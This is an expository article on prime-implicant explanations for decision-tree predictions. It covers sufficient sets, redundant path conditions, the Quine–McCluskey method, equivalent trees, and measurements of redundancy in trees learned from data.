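# Prime-implicant explanations for decision-tree predictions: sufficiency, non-redundancy and succinctness

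## Decision trees and the logic needed to explain them

A prime-implicant explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision, but would no longer do so if any fact were removed. Researchers have studied such explanations for many kinds of classifier. Decision trees are an unusual case because some of the tests that lead to a result may have no bearing on it, yet most people who use a tree think it needs no further explanation, since they can read those tests.

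A decision tree sorts inputs into classes by a series of tests. Each input is a list of values for a fixed set of features, such as a patient's age or the length of a message. The first node, called the root, tests one feature, and each outcome leads along a branch to another node. That node either tests a feature or is a leaf, where testing stops. Each leaf has a class, which is the tree's prediction for every input that reaches that leaf.

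*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) adapts a small example from a textbook, a tree that predicts whether somebody will read or skip a message. The root tests the message's length, and a long message leads to "skips". For a short message, the tree tests the thread. A new thread leads to "reads", while a follow-up leads to a test on the author. A known author gives "reads" and an unknown one gives "skips". The tree has three tests and four leaves, and a short follow-up from a known author goes through all three tests.

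Features can also be numbers, which the tree compares with thresholds. The *Decision Trees* page in the documentation for scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, shows a tree that classifies iris flowers by petal width. A width of at most 0.80 cm gives the first class, a width above 0.80 cm and up to 1.75 cm gives the second, and anything wider gives the third. A flower with petals 1.5 cm wide goes through two tests, both on petal width.

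A program usually builds these trees from labelled examples, working down from the root. At each node, it picks the test that best separates the classes among the examples that reach that node. One common measure is Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the share of a class at the node. It is 0 when all the examples belong to one class and 0.5 when two classes split them evenly. The program chooses the test that gives the lowest average impurity across the branches, weighted by the number of examples in each. Because the program uses an average, it picks tests near the root that are useful over many examples, but each test stays on the path of every input that passes through it, including inputs for which it is useless.

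### Why the path came to serve as the explanation

A given input, called the instance, follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. The tests along that path, with their outcomes, are its path conditions. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) states the underlying assumptions that every possible input fits some path, no input fits two, and no path contains contradictory conditions. Real trees do not always meet these assumptions. Izza and colleagues point to learning tools that have produced contradictory paths, and to a well-known tree with dead ends, where some inputs fit no path. Contradictory paths are easy to remove, and the theory assumes that they have been removed.

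With these assumptions in place, the path conditions are a correct explanation in the sense that any other input that meets them ends at the same leaf and so gets the same class. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, call the path conditions the "direct reason" for a prediction. They trace the reputation of trees to two properties: a person can state what each node means and can read off a reason for each prediction. The explanation may also be short, since a path in a shallow tree mentions only a handful of features even when the data have hundreds.

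The best-known statement of this reputation is by Breiman (2001), a statistician and one of the developers of the CART method for growing trees: "On interpretability, trees rate an A+." His evidence was an anecdote from the late 1970s, when he studied delays in Colorado criminal cases and grew a large tree to predict the time from arraignment to sentencing. He showed the tree to the state's assembled judges. One split was on District N, where cases took longer, and as he left he heard one judge tell another that he had known "those guys in District N" were dragging their feet.

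The judge learned a fact about a district from a picture of the whole tree. Breiman did not discuss whether the path of one defendant's case would have explained that case's predicted delay well. He used the A+ to contrast the interpretability of single trees with their accuracy, which he graded B. He gave random forests, which take a vote among many trees, the top mark for prediction but an F for interpretability. On a letter-recognition data set, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test cases and a forest 3.4%.

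The view that decision trees are interpretable has lasted. The scikit-learn documentation lists "simple to understand and to interpret" first among their advantages, and adds that Boolean logic easily explains what a tree does. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, this view also motivates much of the recent work on learning optimal trees, even though nobody has a rigorous definition of interpretability. Without one, the view is hard to refute, so critics have asked the narrower question of whether the path used to explain a prediction is as short as it could be.

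That complaint is older than Breiman's essay. Cendrowska (1987), in *PRISM*, described an optician who must choose between hard contact lenses, soft ones and none. The choice depends on four facts about the patient: age group, prescription, astigmatism and rate of tear production. ID3, a tree-learning algorithm by Ross Quinlan, puts tear production at the root because knowing it most reduces the average uncertainty about the decision, from 1.33 bits to 0.78. But a patient who is in the oldest age group, long-sighted and astigmatic cannot have contact lenses, whatever her tear production. An optician sees this in about thirty seconds, while an expert system that runs the tree cannot answer until somebody has done the tear test, which takes time and costs a fee. Cendrowska asked readers to imagine a medical system in which the unnecessary test involved surgery.

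She blamed the form of the tree and proposed abandoning it. Her own algorithm, PRISM, learns separate if-then rules directly from the examples. In the same year Quinlan (1987), in *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, kept the tree as a starting point, turned its paths into rules and used the training cases to generalise them. The rules were usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases. But they don't help explain a decision that the original tree has already made, since rules that are more accurate than the tree must sometimes disagree with it. To explain that decision, one has to keep the tree as it is and establish which of its tests the prediction depended on, and logic provides a way to do this.

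### A tree as a logical formula

In the simplest setting, every feature has the value 0 or 1, and there are two classes, also written 0 and 1. The features are x1, x2 and so on, and an instance is a list of their values. A condition, which logicians call a literal, is a statement about the value of one feature, such as "x3 = 1". An instance either meets a condition or breaks it. A conjunction joins conditions with "and" and is true only if all of them are true. A disjunction joins statements with "or" and is true if at least one of them is true.

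A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of values of its features, each of which is also 0 or 1. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a function of four features can be written as a table with sixteen rows. Every tree of the simple kind computes such a function. Features restricted to 0 and 1 can still represent conditions such as "the colour is green or dark" or "the petal width is at most 0.80 cm", though numerical features bring some complications.

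Each path of a tree is a conjunction of its conditions, and the whole tree is a disjunction of paths. In the message tree, let x1 = 1 stand for a short message, x2 = 1 for a follow-up, x3 = 1 for a known author and class 1 for "reads". Two paths lead to class 1, so the tree predicts 1 exactly when

(x1 = 1 and x2 = 0) or (x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 and x3 = 1).

The paths to class 0 carry the same information. They are "x1 = 0" and "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 and x3 = 0". Since every input fits exactly one path, the tree predicts 1 whenever the input fits neither of these. An input fails to fit a path as soon as it breaks one of the path's conditions. Writing that out for both paths gives a second formula for class 1:

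(x1 = 1) and (x1 = 0 or x2 = 0 or x3 = 1).

The first formula is in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "and"s, and the second is in conjunctive normal form, an "and" of "or"s. Audemard and colleagues note that either can be produced from the tree in time linear in the tree's size. For most kinds of formula, converting one form to the other can take very long. A tree gives both quickly because it lists its paths to each class.

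The second formula is more useful for explanations because it shows that a prediction of 1 is guaranteed once at least one condition is violated on every path to class 0. In the message tree, "short" violates a condition on the first such path, and "known author" violates one on the second. The tree therefore predicts "reads" for any short message from a known author, whatever the thread, although the path for a follow-up also includes a condition on the thread.

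Different decision trees can compute the same function. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two trees for "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1", one that tests x1 first and one that tests x2 first. The trees agree on every input, but when both features are 0, the path is "x1 = 0" in the first tree and "x2 = 0" in the second. If x1 is missing and x2 is 0, a person following the first tree cannot get past the root, while the second tree gives the answer after one test.

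In practice, different trees often compute the same function. McTavish and colleagues collected all the small trees that scored close to the best on COMPAS, a data set about the re-arrest of released prisoners. They found about 12,800 trees but only about 2,100 different functions. A learning program returns one of these trees, and its choice among equivalent trees is arbitrary. So a path partly reflects what the classifier does and partly how that tree happens to order its tests.

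### The running tree

One small tree is enough to show the difficulty in full. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, started from the Boolean function

(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4),

where "x1" is short for "x1 = 1". It has the same shape as a pair of rules that Cendrowska had used against trees in 1987. They gave a tree-learning program all sixteen combinations of values with the correct classes, and it returned this tree:

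```
x1 = 1
    x2 = 1: class 1
    x2 = 0
        x3 = 1
            x4 = 1: class 1
            x4 = 0: class 0
        x3 = 0: class 0
x1 = 0
    x3 = 1
        x4 = 1: class 1
        x4 = 0: class 0
    x3 = 0: class 0
```

The tree has seven leaves and so seven paths, three to class 1 and four to class 0. The last column of the table shows how many of the sixteen possible instances follow each path.

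| Path | Conditions | Class | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | x1 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| P2 | x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P3 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Q1 | x1 = 0, x3 = 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Q2 | x1 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Q3 | x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Q4 | x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | 0 | 1 |

The function consists of two short rules, "x1 and x2" and "x3 and x4", but only the first corresponds to a single path in the tree, P3. The tests on x1 and x2 come first, so the four instances with x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 end up at three different leaves. Two of them follow P1, one follows P2, and the one in which all four features are 1 follows P3.

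The instance (x1, x2, x3, x4) = (1, 0, 1, 1) follows P2, and the tree predicts class 1. An explanation based on the path cites all four features, but x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 are enough to guarantee the prediction. With those two values fixed, the input follows P1 if x1 = 0, P2 if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and P3 if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and all three paths end in class 1. Including x2 = 0 is also misleading, because it suggests that this value helped to produce class 1, when in this function setting x2 to 1 can only favour class 1.

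Pruning the tree will not fix this because, as Izza and colleagues observe, one cannot remove any node without losing accuracy. Reordering the tests only changes which instances have redundant conditions on their paths. A tree that tests x3 and then x4 first would give (1,0,1,1) a path of two conditions, but (1,1,1,0) would go through all four tests, although x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 are enough to determine its prediction. Every tree for this function has the same defect. Take the instance in which the feature tested at the root is 1, its partner in the "and" is 0, and the other two features are both 1. Those other two features determine the prediction, but the path still includes the root's test. To find a shorter explanation for such an instance, one has to leave the tree as it is and work out which of the path's conditions the prediction needs.

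## Sufficient conditions and prime implicants

The running tree gives class 1 to the instance (1,0,1,1) because x3 = 1 and x4 = 1, and no values of x1 and x2 could change that. Stating the same idea for any classifier takes a little notation. Let κ(x) be the class that the classifier gives to an input x, let v be the instance, and let c = κ(v) be its prediction. A set S of features is a sufficient set for v if the following holds:

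for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S, then κ(x) = c.

In other words, if the features in S have the instance's values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. Izza and colleagues call such a set a weak abductive explanation.

For (1,0,1,1), the set {x3, x4} is sufficient, but {x1, x3} is not, because (1,0,1,0) has the same values for x1 and x3 and gets class 0. Of the sixteen possible feature sets, four are sufficient for this instance: {x3, x4}, {x1, x3, x4}, {x2, x3, x4} and the set of all four features, which are the features tested on path P2.

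### What a sufficient set does not establish

A sufficient set need not be necessary. For the instance (1,1,1,1), the set {x1, x2} is sufficient but not necessary, because if both features change to 0, the tree still predicts class 1 from x3 and x4. Changing the prediction to class 0 requires changing at least one feature in each of the pairs {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) studies both sufficient and necessary reasons. Its necessary reasons correspond to contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can be changed to get a different prediction. The instance (1,1,1,1) has four of these, each with one feature from each pair, such as {x1, x3}.

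Sufficiency concerns only what the tree predicts for other inputs, so a sufficient set is not a list of causes in the world. Suppose that Breiman's tree for court delays predicted a long wait for every case in District N that involved a certain charge. The district and the charge would then guarantee the prediction, but they would not show that moving the case to another district would shorten the wait.

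A sufficient condition guarantees a classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, trained a simple probabilistic classifier to tell Republicans from Democrats in the US House of Representatives by their positions on 16 key votes. It was 91.0% accurate. For one Republican, nine votes were enough to guarantee the output "Republican", whatever the other seven were. The classifier would therefore misclassify any Democrat who cast the same nine votes. Conversely, a set of votes that only Republicans in the data have cast may not be sufficient, since the classifier could still output "Democrat" for a combination that includes those votes but that nobody has cast yet.

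### Removing features one at a time

Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. If S is sufficient and T contains S, then every input that agrees with the instance on T also agrees with it on S, and so gets class c. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

Monotonicity makes it easier to check whether a sufficient set S contains superfluous features. It is enough to remove each feature in turn, check whether the rest are still sufficient, and put the feature back. For a set of 20 features, this takes 20 tests, while testing every subset would take more than a million. To see why single removals are enough, suppose some smaller set R inside S were sufficient. R would lack at least one feature of S, say feature i, so R would lie inside the set "S without i". By monotonicity, "S without i" would also be sufficient, and the test for feature i would have found this. So if removing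 any single feature makes S insufficient, removing several does too. Algorithms that compute explanations from trees rely on this fact.

A prime-implicant explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one of its features is removed. The instance (1,0,1,1) has one, {x3, x4}, while (1,1,1,1) has two, {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}. In the second case, {x1, x2} is not sufficient without x1, but changing x1 alone would not change the prediction, because {x3, x4} still guarantees it.

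Every prediction of a decision tree has at least one such explanation. The full set of features is always sufficient, because only the instance itself matches on all of them, and one can remove features until removing any other would make the set insufficient. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, prove that sufficient explanations always exist when all inputs have the same size, but may not exist for graphs and strings, where one whole input can be part of another. For example, "great" can be a complete positive review, but it also occurs in "not great", so if an explanation has to be a piece of the text, even the entire review cannot guarantee the label. Weinbauer and colleagues found such conflicts in nine of the ten data sets of molecules, proteins, peptides and text they examined.

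### Prime implicants and the simplification of formulas

The term "prime implicant" comes from logic. Each class c has a function that equals 1 when the classifier predicts c and 0 otherwise. A conjunction of conditions is an implicant of this function if the function equals 1 for every input that meets the conjunction. It is a prime implicant if it stops being an implicant no matter which condition is dropped. Since each class has its own function, the definition works for any number of classes.

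Four features that are each 1, 0 or absent give 81 possible conjunctions. In the running tree, 17 of them are implicants of class 1, but only two are prime: "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" and "x3 = 1 and x4 = 1". Class 0 has four prime implicants, each of which sets one feature from each pair to 0. A prime implicant covers an instance if all its conditions are true of that instance. A prime-implicant explanation is a prime implicant of the predicted class that covers the instance.

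The philosopher W. V. Quine developed the idea in two papers, from 1952 and 1955, on simplifying truth functions, also called Boolean functions. He wanted to find the shortest "or" of "and"s equivalent to a given formula. The shortest version needs only prime implicants, because a shorter implicant can replace any that isn't prime. Edward McCluskey built on this work in 1956, and the resulting procedure is named after both of them. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also credit Archie Blake, whose 1937 doctoral thesis was about canonical formulas. Joining all of a function's prime implicants with "or" gives its Blake canonical form.

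The procedure first generates the prime implicants by merging conjunctions. If one conjunction contains a condition and another contains its opposite, the procedure drops both and joins the remaining conditions, provided that the result contains no contradiction. In the running tree, the paths P2 (x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1) and P3 (x1 = 1, x2 = 1) have opposite conditions on x2, so they merge into "x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 and x4 = 1". This result and P1 (x1 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1) have opposite conditions on x1, so they merge into "x3 = 1 and x4 = 1". The procedure then removes every conjunction that contains all the conditions of a shorter one, in this case P1, P2 and the intermediate result. This leaves "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" and "x3 = 1 and x4 = 1", the two rules that the tree had broken up.

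The procedure then picks the fewest prime implicants that together cover the whole function. That makes sense for simplifying a formula, but it can lose explanations. Take a tree that tests x1 at the root, then x2 if x1 = 1 or x3 if x1 = 0, and predicts class 1 when the second test finds a 1. Its shortest formula is

(x1 = 1 and x2 = 1) or (x1 = 0 and x3 = 1).

"x2 = 1 and x3 = 1" is also a prime implicant. The formula omits it because the other two already cover all its inputs. It is still a valid second explanation for the instance (1,1,1), and it includes x3, which the instance's path never tests. McTavish and colleagues give a similar example, a tree whose shortest formula has two cases for a positive prediction, although there are three separate reasons for that prediction.

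### From formulas to explanations

Shih, Choi and Darwiche were the first to use prime implicants to explain a classifier's decisions, and they called the results PI-explanations. Their classifiers were Bayesian networks, which compute probabilities, but applying a threshold to the probability gives a function from features to yes or no. They converted that function into a decision diagram, which resembles a tree whose branches can rejoin, and computed the prime implicants from the diagram.

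Their small example is a classifier for university admissions with four features: work experience, first-time application, passing the entrance exam and a satisfactory grade average. It admits anyone whose estimated probability of admission is at least 0.50. An experienced first-time applicant who failed the exam and has poor grades has an estimated probability of 0.2552 and is rejected. The only PI-explanation for the rejection is the failed exam together with the poor grades. An applicant with all four features in their favour has an estimated probability of 0.9971 and is admitted. This decision has three PI-explanations. One consists of work experience and good grades, and the other two have three features each.

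Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva reached the same notion through abduction, the search for hypotheses that would explain an observation. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) links it to prime implicants, and *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) sets out the correspondence. The observation is the prediction, the background theory is a logical encoding of the model, and the hypotheses are the instance's feature values. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and entails the observation. Consistency always holds because the instance itself satisfies every hypothesis, so an abductive explanation is a sufficient set of feature values that stops being sufficient if any value is removed.

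Darwiche and Hirth then introduced another term, "sufficient reason", in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). They also defined the complete reason for a decision, which joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". For (1,1,1,1) in the running tree, the complete reason is "(x1 = 1 and x2 = 1) or (x3 = 1 and x4 = 1)". They proved that the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons. Two instances can get the same class for entirely different reasons, as (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) do in this tree.

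Darwiche and Ji confirm that sufficient reasons, PI-explanations and abductive explanations correspond to one another. The remaining confusion is whether a given term implies that the explanation contains nothing superfluous.

| Name | Where it occurs | What it denotes |
|---|---|---|
| PI-explanation | Shih and colleagues | prime-implicant explanation |
| Abductive explanation | Izza and colleagues | prime-implicant explanation |
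| Sufficient reason | *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* | prime-implicant explanation |
| Weak abductive explanation | Izza and colleagues | sufficient set |
| Sufficient explanation | Weinbauer and colleagues | sufficient set |
| Direct reason | Audemard and colleagues | path conditions |

"Sufficient reason" is the name most likely to mislead, because its definition varies. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) defines it as a minimal set of the instance's characteristics, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report it as a name for sufficient sets in general. "Minimal" is also ambiguous. Shih and colleagues introduce their notion as the "smallest" subset of features that makes the others irrelevant, but their formal definition requires only that no feature can be removed from the subset without losing this property. This is why the successful applicant has explanations of different lengths.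 An explanation with the fewest features is a shortest explanation, and finding one is a harder problem.

### Why prime implicants?

The case for explaining predictions in this way rests on four requirements for an explanation:

1. It guarantees the prediction.
2. It is true of the instance.
3. It contains nothing that one could remove without losing the guarantee.
4. It depends on the function that the classifier computes, and not on how somebody happened to draw the tree.

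Suppose also that an explanation is a conjunction of conditions, each fixing the value of one feature. A conjunction is an implicant of the predicted class if it guarantees the prediction, and it covers the instance if the instance satisfies it. An implicant is prime if it stops guaranteeing the prediction when any condition is removed. The explanations that meet the first three requirements are therefore exactly the prime implicants that cover the instance. They also meet the fourth, because their definition depends only on which inputs get which class, not on the tree's nodes or paths.

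This reasoning is valid, so anyone who wants a different kind of explanation has to reject one of the requirements or the supposition about form, which is easy to overlook. If explanations may contain "or", the complete reason is a serious alternative because it guarantees the prediction, is true of the instance and depends only on the function. When several prime implicants explain the prediction, the complete reason also covers more inputs than any one of them, though it may be much longer.

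Conditions that combine features cause a similar difficulty. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool for querying decision trees whose tests can involve several features. One of its trees predicts that a cup of water is liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater lies between 0 and 100 degrees. For a room at −10 degrees and a heater that adds 20, the tool's explanation is that the sum lies between 0 and 100. A prime-implicant explanation would repeat the input, because it would have to fix both numbers. If it fixed only one, the water could still be ice or steam. Izza and colleagues restrict their theory to trees in which each node tests a single feature.

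Requiring a guarantee against every change makes explanations longer. For the Republican member in the voting example, Shih and colleagues also computed a less demanding explanation, which holds the member's "no" votes fixed and contains the fewest "yes" votes that preserve the prediction. Three of the seven "yes" votes were enough, whereas the shortest PI-explanation has nine votes because the prediction must hold however the other votes change. Somebody who regards the "no" votes as background may well find the three votes more useful. Other ways to shorten explanations are to accept a high probability in place of certainty or to ignore inputs that cannot occur. Each approach weakens the guarantee in a specific way, so a user should know which guarantee an explanation offers.

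An explanation must be true of the instance it explains. Without this requirement, "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" would count as an explanation for (1,0,1,1) because it guarantees class 1, which hardly anyone would accept. The requirement is difficult to apply to inputs that are only partly known, and State and colleagues object that sufficient reasons are not defined for them. Their example is a tree with one split that predicts class 1 if x2 is at least 1 and class 0 otherwise. If only x1 = 2 is known, both classes are possible. Their tool returns one answer for each class, with the condition on x2 that leads to it.

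The objection is correct for definitions that start from a complete instance, but sufficiency extends to partial inputs without much trouble. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev define it for any consistent set of conditions, whether or not the set comes from a complete instance. If the known values determine the prediction, they form a sufficient set, and one can remove the superfluous ones as usual. Otherwise, there is no prediction to explain yet. The two answers in the example are still useful, but they tell the user what would lead to each class rather than explain a prediction. In this tree, "x2 is at least 1" is a prime implicant of class 1, so even these answers do not require a different kind of condition.

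State and colleagues prefer to use the decision-tree path, rather than a prime implicant, as the explanation. They simplify the path, reducing "x > 0 and x > 5" to "x > 5", but keep conditions that are redundant only because other paths lead to the same class. They give three reasons: an instance may have several prime-implicant explanations, so the choice is ambiguous; computing one is intractable in general; and a non-redundant explanation may become redundant when a user adds further constraints.

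The ambiguity is real. The point about computation matters little for ordinary decision trees, since Izza and colleagues have algorithms that run in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev computed an explanation for an artificial tree with 1,203 nodes and 401 features in 1.71 seconds. The point about added constraints is correct. In the running tree, if a user declares that x4 is always 1, then x3 = 1 alone guarantees class 1, and x4 becomes redundant in {x3, x4}. This matters for a tool like theirs, in which the answer to one query can become part of the next, but someone explaining a single decision can just compute the explanation again.

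A user may also want to see the path through the tree that led to a prediction. An engineer looking for a fault needs it, and so does a patient who asks why the clinic ordered a particular test. Izza and colleagues argue that unnecessary conditions can distract a doctor who wants to know which symptoms settled a diagnosis from the ones that matter. It is reasonable to give these users different answers because they have different questions, but it is a mistake to present the path as if every condition on it were needed for the result.

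### Trees that compute the same function

The remaining requirement, that the way the tree is drawn should not matter, has received the most detailed study. McTavish and colleagues examined how much depends on the choice between trees that agree on every input. Gini importance, a common score that credits each feature with the reduction in impurity from its splits, depends on this choice. For the function "x1 and x2", where each feature is independently true half the time, the feature that the tree tests second gets twice the importance of the one it tests first, so swapping the order of the tests reverses the scores. With ten features joined by "and", and two irrelevant ones added, the scores varied widely across three equivalent trees, and some useful features scored almost as low as the irrelevant ones.

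Equivalent trees are also common. McTavish and colleagues examined the COMPAS data on re-arrest and three other data sets, collecting trees that had at most three levels of tests and a training score close to the best. The table gives averages over five splits of the data. Its middle column leaves out trees with a final test that gives the same class for either outcome.

| Data set | Near-best trees | Without pointless final splits | Different functions |
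|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon acceptance | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

To fix this, they replaced the tree with the shortest "or" of "and"s for each class, which they computed with the Quine–McCluskey method. They proved that this representation agrees with the tree on complete inputs and none of its terms contains a redundant feature. On an input with missing values, it gives a prediction exactly when every way of filling them in would lead to that prediction. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the procedure, two trees have the same representation if and only if they compute the same function.

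The result about missing values is useful in practice because anyone who follows the path has to stop at the first missing answer. McTavish and colleagues deleted each feature value with probability one half and counted the cases that a tree could still classify. Using all the sufficient sets, they could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as by following the path, depending on the data set. They also gave the features random costs and searched for the cheapest order in which to obtain them. On all four data sets, this cost less on average than obtaining features in the order of the tree's tests. So even someone who cares about the procedure, like the optician who wants to avoid an unnecessary tear test, has no special reason to follow the tree as drawn.

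Marques-Silva and Ignatiev agree with the aim but found two problems with the method, one of which is its running time. They constructed trees with 2r + 1 features and 6r + 3 nodes that have at least 2ʳ prime implicants for one class, so a method that lists all of them can take exponential time. When they tested the software that McTavish and colleagues had used, it took about 46 minutes on a tree with 39 nodes. They stopped it after nearly 42 hours on a tree with 45 nodes.

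The other problem is that the shortest formula may not be unique. Consider the function of three features that is 1 unless all three have the same value. It has six prime implicants, and there are two different ways to cover it with three of them:

- (x1 = 1 and x2 = 0) or (x2 = 1 and x3 = 0) or (x3 = 1 and x1 = 0)
- (x1 = 0 and x2 = 1) or (x2 = 0 and x3 = 1) or (x3 = 0 and x1 = 1)

If a program returned one formula for the first tree and the other for an equivalent tree, comparing them would wrongly suggest that the trees differ. McTavish and colleagues had guarded against this by sorting the prime implicants and requiring the program to choose among them deterministically, and their proof holds under those conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that nobody has formally shown that the software chooses deterministically, although McTavish and colleagues report having inspected and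 tested it.

This casts little doubt on the counts in the table. The trees were small enough for the slow method, and an error of this kind could only make equivalent trees look different. If there were any such errors, the true number of different functions would be lower and there would be more duplication.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also showed that one can compare two trees without computing any formula. Their method pairs each path of the first tree with each path of the second that leads to a different class, and checks whether some input could follow both. The trees disagree on any such input, and if there is none, they compute the same function. The running time grows polynomially with the sizes of the trees. The comparison took 3.7 seconds for two trees of 1,203 nodes and just under eight minutes for two of 6,003 nodes.

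They also proved that equivalent trees have exactly the same sufficient sets, so prime-implicant explanations do not depend on how a tree is structured. If an explanation is valid for one tree but not for another, the two trees must therefore classify at least one input differently. Conversely, two classifiers that have the same prime implicants for every class compute the same function.

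## How much redundancy tree paths contain

The conditions on a tree path always guarantee the prediction, so a path fails to be a prime-implicant explanation only if it includes a condition that the prediction does not need. Such a path is redundant. In the running tree, five of the seven paths are redundant (all except P3 and Q1). Eight of the sixteen possible inputs follow these five paths, and on average 40% of the conditions on them are unnecessary. Researchers have taken the same three measurements on real trees and asked whether a better tree could avoid redundancy.

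### Redundancy that no tree can avoid

For some functions, every tree has redundant paths, and the number of redundant tests on a path has no upper limit. Izza and colleagues proved this in 2022 with the function "x1 or x2 or ... or xm", which is 1 if at least one of its m features is 1. They assume the tree is exact, meaning it classifies every input correctly, and never tests a feature whose value can no longer affect the result.

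1. The root tests one of the features. If its value is 1, the function is 1 whatever the other values are, so this branch ends in a leaf of class 1.
2. If the value is 0, the result depends on whether any of the other m − 1 features is 1. This is the original problem with one feature fewer, so the next node tests another feature, and again the value 1 leads straight to a leaf of class 1.
3. The tree cannot stop while every value so far is 0 and some feature remains untested, because both classes are still possible. It therefore tests all m features in a chain.
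4. The last leaf of class 1 lies at the end of a path with m conditions. The first m − 1 of them state that a feature is 0, and the last states that a feature is 1. That last condition guarantees class 1 by itself, so the other m − 1 are redundant.

The argument holds for any order of the tests, so it applies whichever learning program builds the tree. No smaller exact tree exists, because an exact tree must test each of the m features at least once and the chain tests each exactly once. Izza and colleagues published a weaker result in 2020. They extended the running tree's function to n features, joined in pairs, and identified a path with n conditions, two of which are enough. The later proof covers every exact tree for its function.

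The theorem is about the longest path, which few inputs may follow. If each feature is 1 half the time, half of all inputs reach a leaf after one test and a quarter after two, so the average path has just under two conditions. Long paths become common when the features are rarely 1. Suppose a tree shuts down a machine if any of 20 sensors detects a fault, and each sensor does so independently 1% of the time. When the machine shuts down, the path has about ten conditions on average, and all but one concern sensors that detected no fault.

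### When a tree has no redundant paths

By definition, a tree has no redundant paths exactly when each path is a prime implicant of its class. Izza and colleagues infer that such a tree divides each class into prime implicants that never overlap, since no input follows two paths, and that most functions do not allow such a division.

Every tree for the running example's function has at least one path with redundant conditions. Covering class 1 takes both of the function's prime implicants, but they overlap, since the input (1,1,1,1) satisfies both. Paths in a tree can't overlap, so any tree for this function must split at least one of the implicants and add conditions to the pieces.

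Redundancy is often visible in the shape of a tree. Suppose a tree has two classes and features that are all 0 or 1, and one of its tests has a leaf on one side and further tests on the other. The further tests should lead to both classes, since otherwise they would be pointless, so at least one path through them ends in the same class as the leaf. On that path, the condition from the first test is redundant, because reversing it would send the input straight to the leaf and give the same class. In the message tree, a long message leads directly to "skips", while a short one leads to more tests, one of which can also end in "skips". The path to that second "skips" includes the condition that the message is short, even though long messages also lead to "skips".

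A two-class tree can therefore avoid redundancy only if every test has either two leaves or two further tests below it. Some trees meet this requirement and have no redundant paths, such as the tree that tests x1 and then either x2 or x3, depending on the value of x1. Trees that compute whether an odd number of features are 1 also have no redundant paths, because changing any single feature changes the answer, so every condition is needed. But learning programs grow trees unevenly, stopping early on branches where one class dominates. This produces tests with one leaf and one further test below them, which causes redundancy.

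Izza and colleagues call it "extremely unlikely" that a tree in practice has no redundant paths. Their argument shows that only a narrow set of functions suits such a tree, but not how often learning programs return one of those functions. The argument is also weaker when there are many classes, because the leaf on one side of a test may have a class that does not occur on the other side. Measurements are therefore needed to determine how common redundancy is.

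### Trees learned from data

Izza and colleagues published the main experiments in 2020 and repeated them in their longer 2022 paper. The 2020 version used 80 public data sets and two learning programs. They ran Interpretable AI's optimal-tree learner with a limit of six tests per path, and ITI (Incremental Tree Induction), an older program, with pruning but no such limit. They left out scikit-learn because it accepts only numerical features and many of their data sets had categorical ones.

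On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees were redundant, and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of the feature space, which is the set of all possible combinations of feature values. The averages hide large differences between data sets:

| Data set | Learner | Depth | Paths | Redundant paths | Feature space covered by them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
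| car | Interpretable AI | 6 | 22 | 86% | 89% |
| car | ITI | 11 | 29 | 65% | 41% |
| adult | Interpretable AI | 6 | 42 | 33% | 25% |
| adult | ITI | 17 | 255 | 75% | 91% |
| pendigits | Interpretable AI | 6 | 61 | 0% | 0% |
| pendigits | ITI | 38 | 469 | 25% | 86% |

Redundant paths are very common in decision trees, but not universal. The shallow tree for pendigits, a data set of handwritten digits with ten classes, has none. Of the 30 data sets in the paper's main table, three had an Interpretable AI tree without redundancy and one had an ITI tree without redundancy. These results contradict a 2023 summary in which Izza and colleagues write that trees from well-known learning tools exhibit redundancy "without exception".

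For both programs, about a quarter of the conditions on a typical redundant path were unnecessary, or one or two conditions in a tree with at most six tests per path. This count may understate the redundancy, because the program extracted only one prime-implicant explanation for each redundant path, not necessarily the shortest, and considered only explanations made from conditions on that path.

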